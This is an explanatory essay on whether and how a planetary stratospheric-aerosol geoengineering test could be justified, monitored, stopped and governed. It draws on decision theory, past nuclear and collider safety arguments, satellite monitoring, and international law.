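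The worst case for a planetary test is that the aerosols do lasting harm and warming also turns out to be catastrophic. This is worse than catastrophic warming alone, so maximin rules out the test even if the extra harm is slight. It would also rule out taking any medicine that has side effects and might not work. But if refusing to test might lead a desperate government to use untested aerosols at full strength, refusal could have the worse worst case. Whether maximin rules out the test therefore depends on which disasters are considered. Minimax regret is less one-sided, but it requires knowing how large the losses would be, and nobody does.

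The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a precautionary principle that applies maximin only in cases that meet four conditions. The left column lists the conditions as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them.

| Condition | For a decade-long climate-response test |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | true for monsoons, less so for average temperature |
| The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee | true only if the world would be tolerable without the intervention |
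| The rejected option has unacceptable outcomes | true if the test could cause a famine |
| The outcomes are realistic | a failed monsoon is, but the test alone causing the collapse of civilisation probably isn't |

Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. Refusing to test does not guarantee an acceptable minimum if emissions continue and warming becomes severe. Gardiner's principle therefore gives a stronger reason to refuse when governments are cutting emissions quickly and the world can manage without aerosols. It does not justify forbidding a one-kilogram release, because such a release has no realistic catastrophic outcome.

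*There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single principle captures people's intuitions about caution. It argues that a handful of practices used in navigation capture them better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes an exception for very bad outcomes whose probabilities nobody can assign, but notes a difficulty when avoiding the danger also means giving up very large benefits. Supporters of solar geoengineering could say that this difficulty applies to their case, since a cheap method of limiting warming might be extremely valuable. Sunstein has not found a rule that settles such cases, and his *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) ends with what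 he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### Precaution for and against

Many treaties contain some form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. According to the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A 1998 statement by scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread in Wisconsin went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

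Elliott (2010), in *Geoengineering and the Precautionary Principle*, found many versions of the precautionary principle. An opponent of testing can use the Wingspread version to demand proof of safety first. A supporter can use the Rio version to argue that uncertainty about aerosols is no excuse for delaying a measure against warming, provided that the measure is cost-effective, which is disputed.

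Sunstein's version draws on option value. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Emission cuts preserve that ability for warming, as does small-scale research if it makes a safer intervention available later. A large test may also preserve it, but only by exposing people to another risk of irreversible harm.

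The standard objection to treating refusal as the cautious choice is that warming can also do irreversible damage. Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, note that regulators normally apply precaution to a new product when the existing situation is safe. In European Union law, nobody has yet applied precaution where action and inaction are both dangerous.

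No one has used the principle there to restrain research either, which usually counts as a precaution itself. Davies and Vinders compare the political objections to geoengineering research with opposing a lung cancer treatment because it might encourage people to keep smoking. They don't think such objections are ridiculous, and they would include evidence about political risks in the decision. But they conclude that the principle mainly requires officials to review all the relevant science before deciding. Which risks to accept remains largely a political choice.

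The objection about inaction is strongest when the alternative to testing is severe warming. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols argues that an intervention that creates new threats of catastrophe is not a proper precaution if emission cuts and adaptation could greatly reduce the original threat. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, extends this argument from deployment to research that might make deployment hard to avoid. But McKinnon also assumes that fast enough emission cuts are very unlikely. If so, people will get little protection from the better precaution, even though it is possible.

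McKinnon uses the philosopher Henry Shue's criteria for deciding when to act without exact probabilities. The possible loss must be massive, people must understand how it would happen, the conditions for it must be accumulating, and the cost of prevention must be reasonable. Warming clearly meets these criteria. A severe termination shock would meet them if the world were becoming dependent on aerosols, but a short test that ended on schedule would not create that dependence. This is a good reason to judge a proposed test partly by whether anyone could make it end.

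The *Opinion on Solar Radiation Modification* (2024) by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, contrasts a permanent ban with a moratorium that governments can lift when they know more. The group suggests that they might do so if research produced solid proof that deployment was feasible, needed and safe. Small experiments cannot prove that deployment would be safe for the monsoon, so a moratorium that covered large tests and required such proof would work much like a ban.

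The same opinion says that people have responsibilities to future generations even when they decide to do nothing. It quotes a principle that no generation should leave the next with conditions harder to reverse than those it inherited. Continued emissions and a century-long aerosol programme would both violate that principle.

### Permanent ruin and the distant future

Longtermists hold that present decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the distant future, because there could be so many of them. If 100 million people are born each year for the next million years, 100 trillion people will live in that time. A one-in-a-million risk that none of them will be born is an expected loss of 100 million lives, twice the number saved by an intervention that saves a million lives a year for fifty years. On this reasoning, even a tiny chance of human extinction, or of a collapse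 from which civilisation never recovers, outweighs very large near-term gains.

If the loss in the worked example were a billion instead of 1,000, the acceptable q for a perfect test would fall from 0.8% to about eight in a billion. No climate test could show that its own risk was that low.

But permanent ruin from warming counts too. Suppose warming has a 1% chance of causing it, and a test would eventually remove a hundredth of that risk. That would reduce the overall risk by one in 10,000, so a longtermist should accept the test if its own chance of causing ruin were smaller than that. This limit is more than ten thousand times as high as eight in a billion. Halstead accepts for the sake of argument that reducing such risks is overwhelmingly important, but still describes the decision about research as one of "deep uncertainty".

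Critics object that the argument lets imaginary dangers control every decision. They often call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which argues that higher stakes should lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, replies that the objection doesn't apply when the claimed probability is far from tiny. That reply doesn't help much here, because nobody has shown that a decade-long aerosol test has any appreciable chance of ending civilisation.

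The size of the future is also uncertain. If other dangers carry a 1% chance of extinction each century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 years on average, not a million. The expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk then falls from 100 million lives to one million, much less than the 50 million saved in the example. Some philosophers also deny that failing to bring people into existence harms anyone, and think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would harm the people alive at the time.

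The longtermist argument is therefore a good reason to investigate any plausible way a test could cause permanent ruin, and to avoid becoming dependent on aerosols. But merely being able to imagine such a outcome is weak grounds for rejecting a limited test. The argument also has little bearing on famine, which could kill millions without threatening humanity's long-term survival.

### Nuclear tests with planetary reach

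Scientists have run experiments that some people feared might affect the whole planet. In 1942, physicists designing the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. They calculated that the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. The United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945. A 1946 report again found that the reaction could not reasonably be expected to spread, but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

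The calculation was right and had a large safety margin. It concerned a well-defined process that had to overcome a known loss of energy. No similar calculation can exclude harm from a planetary aerosol test, because the possible harms involve clouds, oceans, crops and governments.

The 1954 test of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, shows how badly a calculation by excellent physicists can fail. The designers expected a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had counted on one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-6, to produce fuel for fusion and had treated the other, lithium-7, as almost inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 and produced more fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The people of Rongelap, one of the affected atolls, returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because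 they feared the remaining contamination.

The Castle Bravo test revealed the mistake only by exposing people to its consequences. Smaller tests might have missed it if they had used a different fuel or different conditions. A process that can be left out of a model in one situation may therefore matter in another. Aerosol forecasts may have similar gaps, since models had failed to reproduce the tiny organic particles recently discovered in the stratosphere.

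Starfish Prime is a closer parallel because its effects spread around the planet and lasted for years. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above the Pacific. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in an artificial radiation belt. The radiation damaged or disabled at least half a dozen satellites, including Britain's first, and some of the electrons remained for about five years.

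Three American explosions in 1958, of between one and two kilotons each, had already created thin radiation belts that faded within weeks. Scientists therefore knew the basic mechanism before Starfish Prime, and American officials had said that any effect on the natural belts would be small and brief. Starfish Prime produced a much stronger and longer-lasting belt. The earlier tests did not prevent this surprise, partly because the new explosion was several hundred times larger. An aerosol programme could avoid that mistake by increasing the dose more gradually, but observing the climate's response to each increase would take decades.

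### Collider safety and flawed arguments

Particle colliders raised a more extreme version of the problem. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

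Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

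The collider analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis calculated. An error would not necessarily mean disaster, but the analysis would no longer support its risk figure.

Ord and colleagues also describe a gap in the collider's safety argument, which Tegmark and Bostrom found five years after it opened. The argument had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's own analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, and if Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow is correct, the gap may have mattered less than they thought. But it is uncomfortable that experts can disagree about the logic of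 a safety case years after the machine has been switched on.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva prompted similar fears about microscopic black holes. A safety review in 2008 argued that any it produced would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. Even if they were stable and neutral, any capable of quickly consuming the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A flaw in one of these arguments would not by itself defeat the others.

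The review gave no numerical probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the review's two authors mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is so small that the chance of a flaw in the reasoning must be vastly larger. The collider has since run for years without any such disaster.

Safety arguments can still be useful. Ord and colleagues recommend independent calculations, arguments based on different theories, and a separate team that tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. They also explain why their reasoning wouldn't forbid dropping a pencil. Without a plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping it seems no more likely to end the world than not dropping it, so the imagined risks cancel out. The same is true of a balloon carrying a kilogram of sulphate.

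A climate-response test could plausibly cause serious harm, but not destroy the Earth. Volcanic eruptions are a natural precedent, but they resemble a maintained aerosol layer less closely than cosmic ray collisions resemble those in a collider. Models and eruptions are also not fully independent evidence, because modellers use eruptions to check and improve their models.

Suppose a review calculated that a test had a one-in-a-million chance of causing the permanent loss of 1,000 in the worked example. If there were a 5% chance that the review was seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of the loss if it was, the true risk would be about 0.05%, which is 500 times the calculated figure but still low enough to justify a test that misses half of failures. If the chances were 20% and 5%, the risk would be about 1%, too high even for a perfect test. The decision would depend almost entirely on how far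 people trusted the review, rather than on the risk it calculated.

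## How a failure would be detected and the intervention stopped

Whether operators could stop a test in time depends on how early they noticed a fault. If the droplets grew too large, instruments could detect it within months, long before any clear change in temperature or rainfall. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from injection to particles, radiative forcing, climate and finally claims of harm. The later steps matter more to the people affected, but measuring them depends more on models. A good monitoring system would therefore catch faults near the start of the chain.

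### Instruments that watch the stratosphere

Reflective lists what instruments would have to measure during a deployment, including the thickness of the aerosol layer, the size and composition of its particles, the temperature around them, and the amounts of ozone, water vapour and chlorine monoxide. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine attacks ozone, so a rise in it could give warning before much ozone was lost.

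Satellites make many of these measurements by limb sounding, which means looking sideways through the edge of the atmosphere to see how conditions change with height. CEOS, a committee that coordinates space agencies' work, calls the older limb-sounding missions "dwindling". It expected the instruments OSIRIS and SMR on the Odin satellite and MLS on NASA's Aura satellite to stop in 2026. Newer instruments mostly measure ozone, water vapour and aerosols.

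| What to watch | Main instruments | Outlook in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sulphur dioxide | TROPOMI | sees a plume until it becomes too dilute |
| Particles at each height | OMPS-LP, OSIRIS | OSIRIS due to end in 2026, more OMPS-LP instruments planned |
| Chlorine compounds and water vapour | MLS, ACE-FTS | both due to end, with no confirmed equivalent |
| Energy balance | CERES, on several satellites | one of them, Terra, has just stopped |

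Salawitch and colleagues (2025) warn of a "data desert" once MLS and ACE-FTS are gone, because no confirmed mission will provide daily profiles of the stratosphere's composition over nearly the whole globe. Observers might then see ozone fall during a test but be unable to tell whether chlorine or a change in the winds caused it.

Ozone varies a good deal even without added aerosols. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) ranks the latest Antarctic hole as the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, though not as deep as other large ones. The previous year's hole was among the smallest in decades. If a test had begun between the two, many people would have blamed it for the difference. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track ozone's long-term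 recovery is disappearing.

The record of the Earth's energy balance is also losing an instrument. NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026* announced that the Terra satellite has finished its scientific work. Terra carried CERES, which measures reflected sunlight and outgoing infrared. Other satellites carry CERES too, so the record does not depend on Terra alone, but scientists have one fewer instrument to check the others against.

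Even a complete energy record would be a poor way to supervise a small test. Yahav and colleagues put the uncertainty of regional measurements at 2–3 W/m², several times the forcing in the proposed climate-response test. They propose measuring the particles instead and calculating how much sunlight the layer reflects. An instrument that observes the Sun through the atmosphere at sunrise and sunset can measure aerosols to within about 5%. They estimate that such a system would cost $150–300 million, compared with $1–3 billion for one that measures the energy balance.

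This method can fail when the aerosol is very dense. After Pinatubo, the cloud blocked so much sunlight that one satellite instrument recorded no aerosol data below 22 km over much of the tropics for about three months. The layer in a climate-response test would be about a tenth as dense, so the problem would mainly affect fresh plumes and larger deployments. Reflective recommends using aircraft, balloons and ground instruments alongside satellites.

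A short gap between satellites can do lasting damage to a record. Suppose an old instrument's last ozone reading is 100 and its replacement's first is 97. If the two never worked at the same time, nobody can tell whether ozone fell by 3% or the new instrument reads lower. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* proposes bridging such gaps with aircraft campaigns and extra balloon launches. These could help scientists compare the two instruments, but they would sample only a small part of the stratosphere.

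Better satellites are planned. ALTIUS, a European mission, will measure ozone, aerosols, nitrogen dioxide and water vapour. NASA's *STRIVE* (2026) describes another planned mission to observe the stratosphere in infrared. But Reflective estimates that new satellites take more than five years to launch after they first receive major funding, and nobody has yet defined in detail what a monitoring system for SAI would need. A government that wanted a purpose-built system for a test in the early 2030s would have to start funding it almost immediately.

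### How soon the climate would show an intervention

Several groups have trained computers to recognise solar geoengineering from climate data alone. In one study summarised by Petchetti and Visioni, Labe, Barnes and Hurrell (2023) used simulations of the same world with and without aerosol injections starting in 2035. Their classifier, a statistical program that sorts data into categories, could recognise the treated world within about a decade. Using only land temperatures, it made no mistakes after roughly the first five years.

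This is faster than the test-length formula might suggest, partly because the classifier only produced a yes-or-no result, and partly because the simulated programme held warming at 1.5°C while emissions continued, so its cooling kept growing. Operators of a public test would already know they were injecting aerosols, but they could still use the method as a check. If the real climate still resembled the untreated simulations after ten years, something would be wrong with either the aerosols or the model.

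Dong, Connolly and Barnes (2026) found that if a country injected aerosols on its own at one of seven latitudes, they could identify which one within about two years. Injecting on one side of the equator leaves a distinctive pattern because it cools one hemisphere more than the other.

Petchetti and Visioni tried a harder problem. They compared five coordinated strategies that all aimed for the same global temperature, 1°C above pre-industrial levels:

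- injection at the equator
- equal injections at 15° north and south
- equal injections at 30° north and south
- equal injections at 60° north and south
- injections at several latitudes, adjusted to control the temperature difference between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles as well as the global average

The study used three simulations of each strategy, all from one climate model, covering 2035 to 2069. Its classifier used yearly temperature and rainfall for the globe and nine regions, plus sea ice near each pole. The classifier was trained on two simulations of each strategy and tested on the third, and this was repeated until each simulation had served as the test.

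At its best, the classifier was right in 13 of the 15 simulations (87%), compared with 20% for guessing. Petchetti and Visioni shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how well a classifier could do by luck, and considered the strategies distinguishable once the real classifier did clearly better for two successive years. This happened in 2043, eight years after the start, when the classifier used all the data, and in 2049 when it used only global averages.

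Global temperature alone could not distinguish the injection strategies, because the simulated operators adjusted the injections every year to keep it on target. The strategies differed mainly in many small regional changes. The strategies that injected at the equator and at 60° were the easiest to recognise because they were the most extreme.

The dates are uncertain. Changing one setting of the classifier moved them by up to about six years. With only three simulations of each strategy, a real but modest difference may have gone undetected for longer than necessary. Another climate model might give different dates, and the real climate may vary in ways the model does not reproduce.

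Petchetti and Visioni also tried to recognise the most complex strategy when it aimed for 1.5°C, which requires less cooling. Their classifier never gave the right answer more than a 41% probability, and the result was not statistically significant. A climate-response test would cool the planet even less, so its operators could not expect to learn quickly from temperature and rainfall that aircraft were injecting at the wrong latitude. Measurements of the particles might show this within months.

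### Whether a country could hide a programme

Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* that a government could not hide a programme large enough to change its neighbours' climate. Satellites that already monitor sulphur from power stations and other sources would detect the plumes soon after release, and observers would notice the aircraft, both long before the climate changed.

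A test that released 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would have to deliver about 5,500 tonnes every day. Based on Reflective's figures, that would take at least twenty converted airliners.

Smith and colleagues accept that someone could easily hide a small process experiment with negligible effects at the surface. According to Reflective, the satellite instrument TROPOMI can detect sulphur dioxide soon after a release, but not once the plume becomes dilute. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding*, simulated a proposed satellite, CAIRT, and found that it could measure releases as small as a few tonnes to some tens of tonnes. With CAIRT in orbit, very few stratospheric sulphur experiments would remain secret.

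Plume detection works for sulphur because the satellites measure sulphur dioxide gas. Silica or calcite particles would not produce this gas, so observers would have to detect the aircraft or the particles themselves. *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere* (2026) examines whether existing kinds of satellite could detect 5 million tonnes a year of alumina or calcite.

Even in an open programme, a country could also exceed its share undetected if several countries were injecting the same material, because winds would mix their particles within weeks. Reflective suggests modelling in advance how injections at different places and times would appear to instruments, so that inspectors could compare the observed layer with the one expected from the declared injections.

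### Why one drought is so hard to attribute

A farmer whose crop has failed wants to know whether the test caused the drought. Scientists can usually answer only a different question, which is how much more likely the test made such a drought. If its annual probability is P₀ without the test and P₁ with it, the share of droughts that the test accounts for is

1 − P₀/P₁

Suppose the aerosols raise the annual risk of drought from 5% to 6%. Five out of six droughts would then have happened anyway, and a farmer would have no way to tell whether the aerosols caused a particular one.

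P₀ has to come from a model, which may underestimate ordinary variation. A study by Kuswanto and colleagues, summarised by Geoengineering News in *Weekly Solar Geoengineering Updates* (2026), compared a set of geoengineering simulations with observed weather in Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2025. The simulated range of daily temperatures and rainfall was consistently too narrow. Such a model might make a once-in-twenty-years drought look like a once-in-a-century event, and people could wrongly blame the aerosols.

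A test might also prevent some droughts, but the people it protected would have no way of knowing. Everyone who suffered a drought would have reason to suspect the test of causing it.

### False alarms

Monitoring more places makes it more likely that one of them will look abnormal by chance. Suppose scientists check rainfall in 20 regions and raise an alarm wherever the result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring without the test. Even if the test has no effect anywhere, the chance of at least one alarm is

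1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

This treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions share some of their weather, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. But if the scientists repeated the check every year for ten years, a false alarm would be almost certain.

Scientists could demand stronger evidence from each region by dividing the 5% threshold by 20, the number of regions. The resulting 0.25% threshold brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but it makes real changes easier to miss. If a region's rainfall had shifted by twice the typical random error, scientists would detect the change about half the time with the original threshold and only 15% of the time with the stricter one. They would need about 2.4 times as many years of data to detect it as reliably as with the original threshold.

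Petchetti and Visioni tested whether each of 20 regional indicators could distinguish the injection strategies by itself. After they corrected for the number of tests, only three could: two measures of rainfall and the sea ice around Antarctica.

Scientists can reduce the problem by naming a few regions and seasons before the test starts and treating changes in any others as a reason to investigate. They could also require a result to persist for several years. But people in a region left off the list would have good reason to object, and any real harm would continue while scientists waited to see whether the result persisted.

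### Deciding in advance when to pause

Raising the dose gradually is a test that continues as long as the dose keeps rising. The operators should therefore write down beforehand what would make them hold the dose, reduce it or stop. A government that has spent billions on a programme can easily explain away a bad result, but this is much harder if it has already published the threshold.

Yahav and colleagues set out four phases, each of which could begin only after the previous one had met agreed criteria, however long that took:

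1. Groups release tiny quantities to check the particles and the instruments.
2. Two or three countries make limited injections and try to identify one another's particles.
3. More countries join, still without any detectable effect on the climate. One deliberately departs from the agreed amount so that the others can practise catching it.
4. Governments or international bodies lead injections that may have detectable effects on the climate.

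The criteria require proof of safety in all three earlier phases before the fourth can begin. But those phases are too small to show how the climate responds, so the criteria would also have to apply during the fourth phase, at every increase in the dose.

Useful criteria depend on how soon each kind of fault would become clear.

| Warning sign | Time before it is reasonably clear | Possible rule |
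|---|---|---|
| Particles much larger than forecast | months | hold the dose until someone can explain it |
| Active chlorine above an agreed limit | a season or two | stop injecting |
| Global cooling far stronger than forecast | several years | reduce the dose |
| Weaker monsoon | decades | no rule can wait for proof |

Governments could agree to stop a test after a monsoon failure, whatever its cause. At the failure rates used earlier (once in twenty years naturally and twice as often with harmful aerosols), stopping after the first failure would end 40% of harmless ten-year tests and 65% of harmful ones, though only after the harm had happened. Waiting for a second failure would end 9% of harmless tests and 26% of harmful ones. Neither rule separates harmless tests from harmful ones well, so governments would have to choose between risking more failed harvests and abandoning more harmless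 tests.

### Adjusting the dose

Operators could also correct the dose as they went along. In feedback control, they would compare the measured temperature with a target each year and change the injection accordingly, much as a thermostat controls a boiler. A simple rule is

dose = planned dose + a × (this year's error) + b × (sum of past errors)

where the error is how far the temperature is above the target, and a and b determine how strongly the operators react. The last term removes a persistent error, such as one caused by droplets that reflect less sunlight than expected.

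If a and b are too large, the operators will adjust the dose in response to random variation in the weather. A year might be 0.1°C too warm by chance, and removing that much warming would take roughly a million extra tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, half the annual dose of the proposed test. The warm year would be over before the extra aerosol had cooled the planet. Smaller values avoid this but take longer to correct a real error.

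Feedback can also hide a fault. If the particles became 20% less effective, the operators would inject 25% more and the temperature would stay on target. Anyone monitoring only the temperature would miss the fault, while the extra material did more damage to ozone. A stopping rule therefore needs a limit on the dose as well as the temperature. Feedback would also interfere with an on-and-off schedule, because it would counteract the temperature changes the schedule was meant to produce.

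The method works best for global temperature, which responds fairly predictably. Nobody could use it to control rainfall in India from year to year, since most of the variation would have causes other than the aerosol.

### Stopping quickly or slowly

The right way to stop depends on what has gone wrong. If the particles were destroying ozone, every further flight would add to the damage, so the operators should ground the aircraft at once. If rapid temperature changes were the main concern, they should reduce the dose gradually to avoid a termination shock.

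During a ten-year test these aims would hardly conflict, because an abrupt stop would rewarm the planet by less than 0.1°C in the first two years. After several decades of increasing doses they might conflict badly, because the operators might have to keep injecting a harmful material for decades to avoid warming the planet too fast. Switching to a different particle might solve this, but only if someone had already tested it.

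A gradual phase-out also requires a working fleet, and money to run it, for years after the decision to end the programme. Yahav and colleagues suggest keeping reserves of particles in several places. They estimate that monitoring would reveal a fall in injection about a year before surface temperatures responded, which would leave time to use the reserves.

Keeping a reserve would be harder with manufactured particles than with sulphur, which is an ordinary industrial commodity. Yahav and colleagues estimate that each W/m² requires about 7 million tonnes of solid particles in the stratosphere, replaced roughly every year. A test at 0.5 W/m² would use 3.5 million tonnes a year. Stardust estimates, in a manufacturing study collected by Geoengineering News, that going from today's 100 tonnes a year to a single plant making 250,000 tonnes a year would take about five years. The test would need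 14 such plants. A six-month reserve would cost almost $9 billion at the study's price of $5 a kilogram, so a programme might well start without one.

### Who would pay for disputed harm

If a country demanded compensation for a severe drought during a test, Yahav and colleagues would first ask whether anyone had exceeded the agreed forcing. If nobody had, the claim would fail, whether or not the drought had occurred. They argue that this would discourage fabricated and exaggerated claims, because measurements of the aerosol layer are much harder to dispute than the cause of a drought.

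The rule is a reasonable way to detect cheating but a poor way to decide who deserves help. A test is partly meant to find out whether the agreed dose does unexpected harm. If it did, the victims would receive nothing, because the operators would have kept to the rules.

Insurance could avoid the argument about causes. A fund financed by the countries running the test would pay automatically whenever rainfall in a region fell below an agreed level. Caribbean governments have had this kind of insurance for hurricanes and earthquakes since 2007, and payments can arrive quickly because nobody has to assess the damage first.

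The fund would also pay for droughts that the test did not cause. If it covered 20 regions and paid whenever a region's rainfall fell below a level expected once in twenty years, it would make about ten payments over the ten-year test even if the aerosols were harmless, and about twenty if they doubled the risk everywhere. At $1 billion a payment, the natural droughts alone would cost $10 billion. That may be a fair price for imposing a risk on people who did not choose it, but the payments would not cover losses that rain gauges cannot measure, such as skin cancer, damaged forests or a drop in crop prices.

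### Particles that carry a signature

In December 2026 Matthew Waxman, Robert Yahav, Amyad Spector and Doron Kushnir proposed on the website Lawfare that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools needed for any decision about solar geoengineering (*Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*). *From Particles to Policy*, which the same four wrote in May, describes how this might work.

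All four have ties to Stardust. *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* identifies Spector as one of the company's founders. The May paper lists Yahav, Spector and Kushnir as working at Stardust Labs, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, declares consulting work for the company. (Eli Waxman, another founder, is a different person.) According to Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet?* (2025), Stardust intends to patent its particle and sell the technology to governments. A rule requiring traceable particles would exclude ordinary sulphur and create a market for products like Stardust's.

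Under the plan, instruments would measure the aerosol layer, and anyone could use the public data to calculate its forcing. Manufacturers would also add small amounts of harmless trace elements or isotopes to each batch of particles, in proportions that served as a code. Twenty markers at ten possible levels each would give 10²⁰ codes, so a hundred million batches could have random codes with very little chance that any two matched. A second, secret signature would identify the factory, so that nobody could simply copy another producer's code.

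The first part is useful, but it doesn't need engineered particles. Satellites already measure the sulphate layers that volcanoes leave, and scientists can calculate the forcing from those measurements. Solid particles of known size would make the calculation more accurate, at least until they clumped together or picked up sulphuric acid. But the calculation covers only the direct effect of the layer, not any change the particles caused in clouds.

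Reading the codes looks much harder than writing them. A silica sphere half a micrometre across contains about four billion atoms, so a marker present at one part per million would amount to roughly 4,000 atoms. After a few months of mixing, a sample of stratospheric air would contain particles from many batches. Dissolving the sample would blend their codes, so a laboratory would have to test particles individually, distinguishing ten levels of each of 20 markers. A code that identified only the country or factory would be easier to read. Stardust released seven papers in May, and none of their summaries mentions a test of tagged particles.

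A government that wanted to cheat could also use untagged sulphur. Inspectors might notice the extra aerosol, but Yahav and colleagues acknowledge that this alone would not identify who was responsible for a small secret programme. Smith and colleagues' work suggests that satellites and aircraft spotters would identify who was behind a large one, even without tags.

Tags would be most helpful in an open programme run by several countries, where they could show who had injected too much or too little, but not whether the agreed amount had weakened a monsoon. A safe test would need mostly the same instruments whichever particle it used, and governments could start building them without releasing anything. Yahav and colleagues' example of nuclear testing shows the limits of good measurement. A global network of sensors detected all six North Korean tests, but the treaty it was built to enforce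 has never taken effect.

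## Who may authorise a test

Someone would have to approve the plan for a test, even if good measurement could show whether the operators were keeping to it. Talati, who founded DSG, reports that no UN agency is able or willing to govern even small solar geoengineering experiments. Few laws clearly forbid a planetary test, either.

### What international law allows

The nearest thing to a global rule is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined. Under the decision, reproduced in the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, governments should ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and its risks have been properly considered. The decision exempts small studies in "a controlled setting" if researchers need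 specific data and have first thoroughly assessed the possible environmental effects.

The stratosphere, unlike a laboratory, is arguably not a controlled setting. ETC Group (2010), a campaign organisation that opposes geoengineering, concluded that computer modelling would qualify for the exemption but virtually no open-air trial could. Umweltbundesamt (2019), the German environment agency, argued that the smallest experiments generally fall outside the decision, because it concerns only activities that may affect biodiversity. The German reading seems better for a one-kilogram release, which would not need the exemption if it could not affect wildlife. A climate-response test would still fall under the decision's restrictions on either reading.

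The decision is also weak. The parties only "invited" governments to follow it, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. During the negotiations, Horton, who studies the politics of geoengineering, predicted that such a decision would matter as a symbol but have negligible practical effect. According to a later decision reproduced by InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, very few governments had reported doing anything to carry out the earlier one.

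Ocean experiments have their own rules. ETC Group (2024) quotes a 2008 decision under the biodiversity convention that asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation, except for small studies in coastal waters. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, adopted an amendment that would go further by binding them to allow ocean fertilisation only as legitimate scientific research, with a permit and a prior assessment. The amendment is not in force because two-thirds of the protocol's fifty or so parties must accept it first, and only about six had done so by the middle of this decade. The parties have considered adding marine cloud brightening to the list of controlled activities, but the amendment would not cover aircraft releasing sulphur into the stratosphere.

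The 1977 ENMOD treaty bans the hostile use of environmental modification. Countries negotiated it after the United States seeded clouds over Vietnam to muddy enemy supply routes. The ban applies to deliberate damage that is widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. A climate-response test would easily exceed both, but the treaty expressly permits peaceful uses. A government that kept injecting after it had good evidence of a neighbour's drought might find it harder to defend the test as peaceful, though the neighbour would still have to show hostile intent.

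States also have a general duty to take reasonable care not to cause significant harm beyond their borders, which normally includes assessing serious risks and notifying the countries concerned. This duty is hard to enforce before the harm is done. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid putting fallout on their territory while the case continued. France exploded several more bombs, then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The court closed the case in 1974 without deciding whether the tests were lawful.

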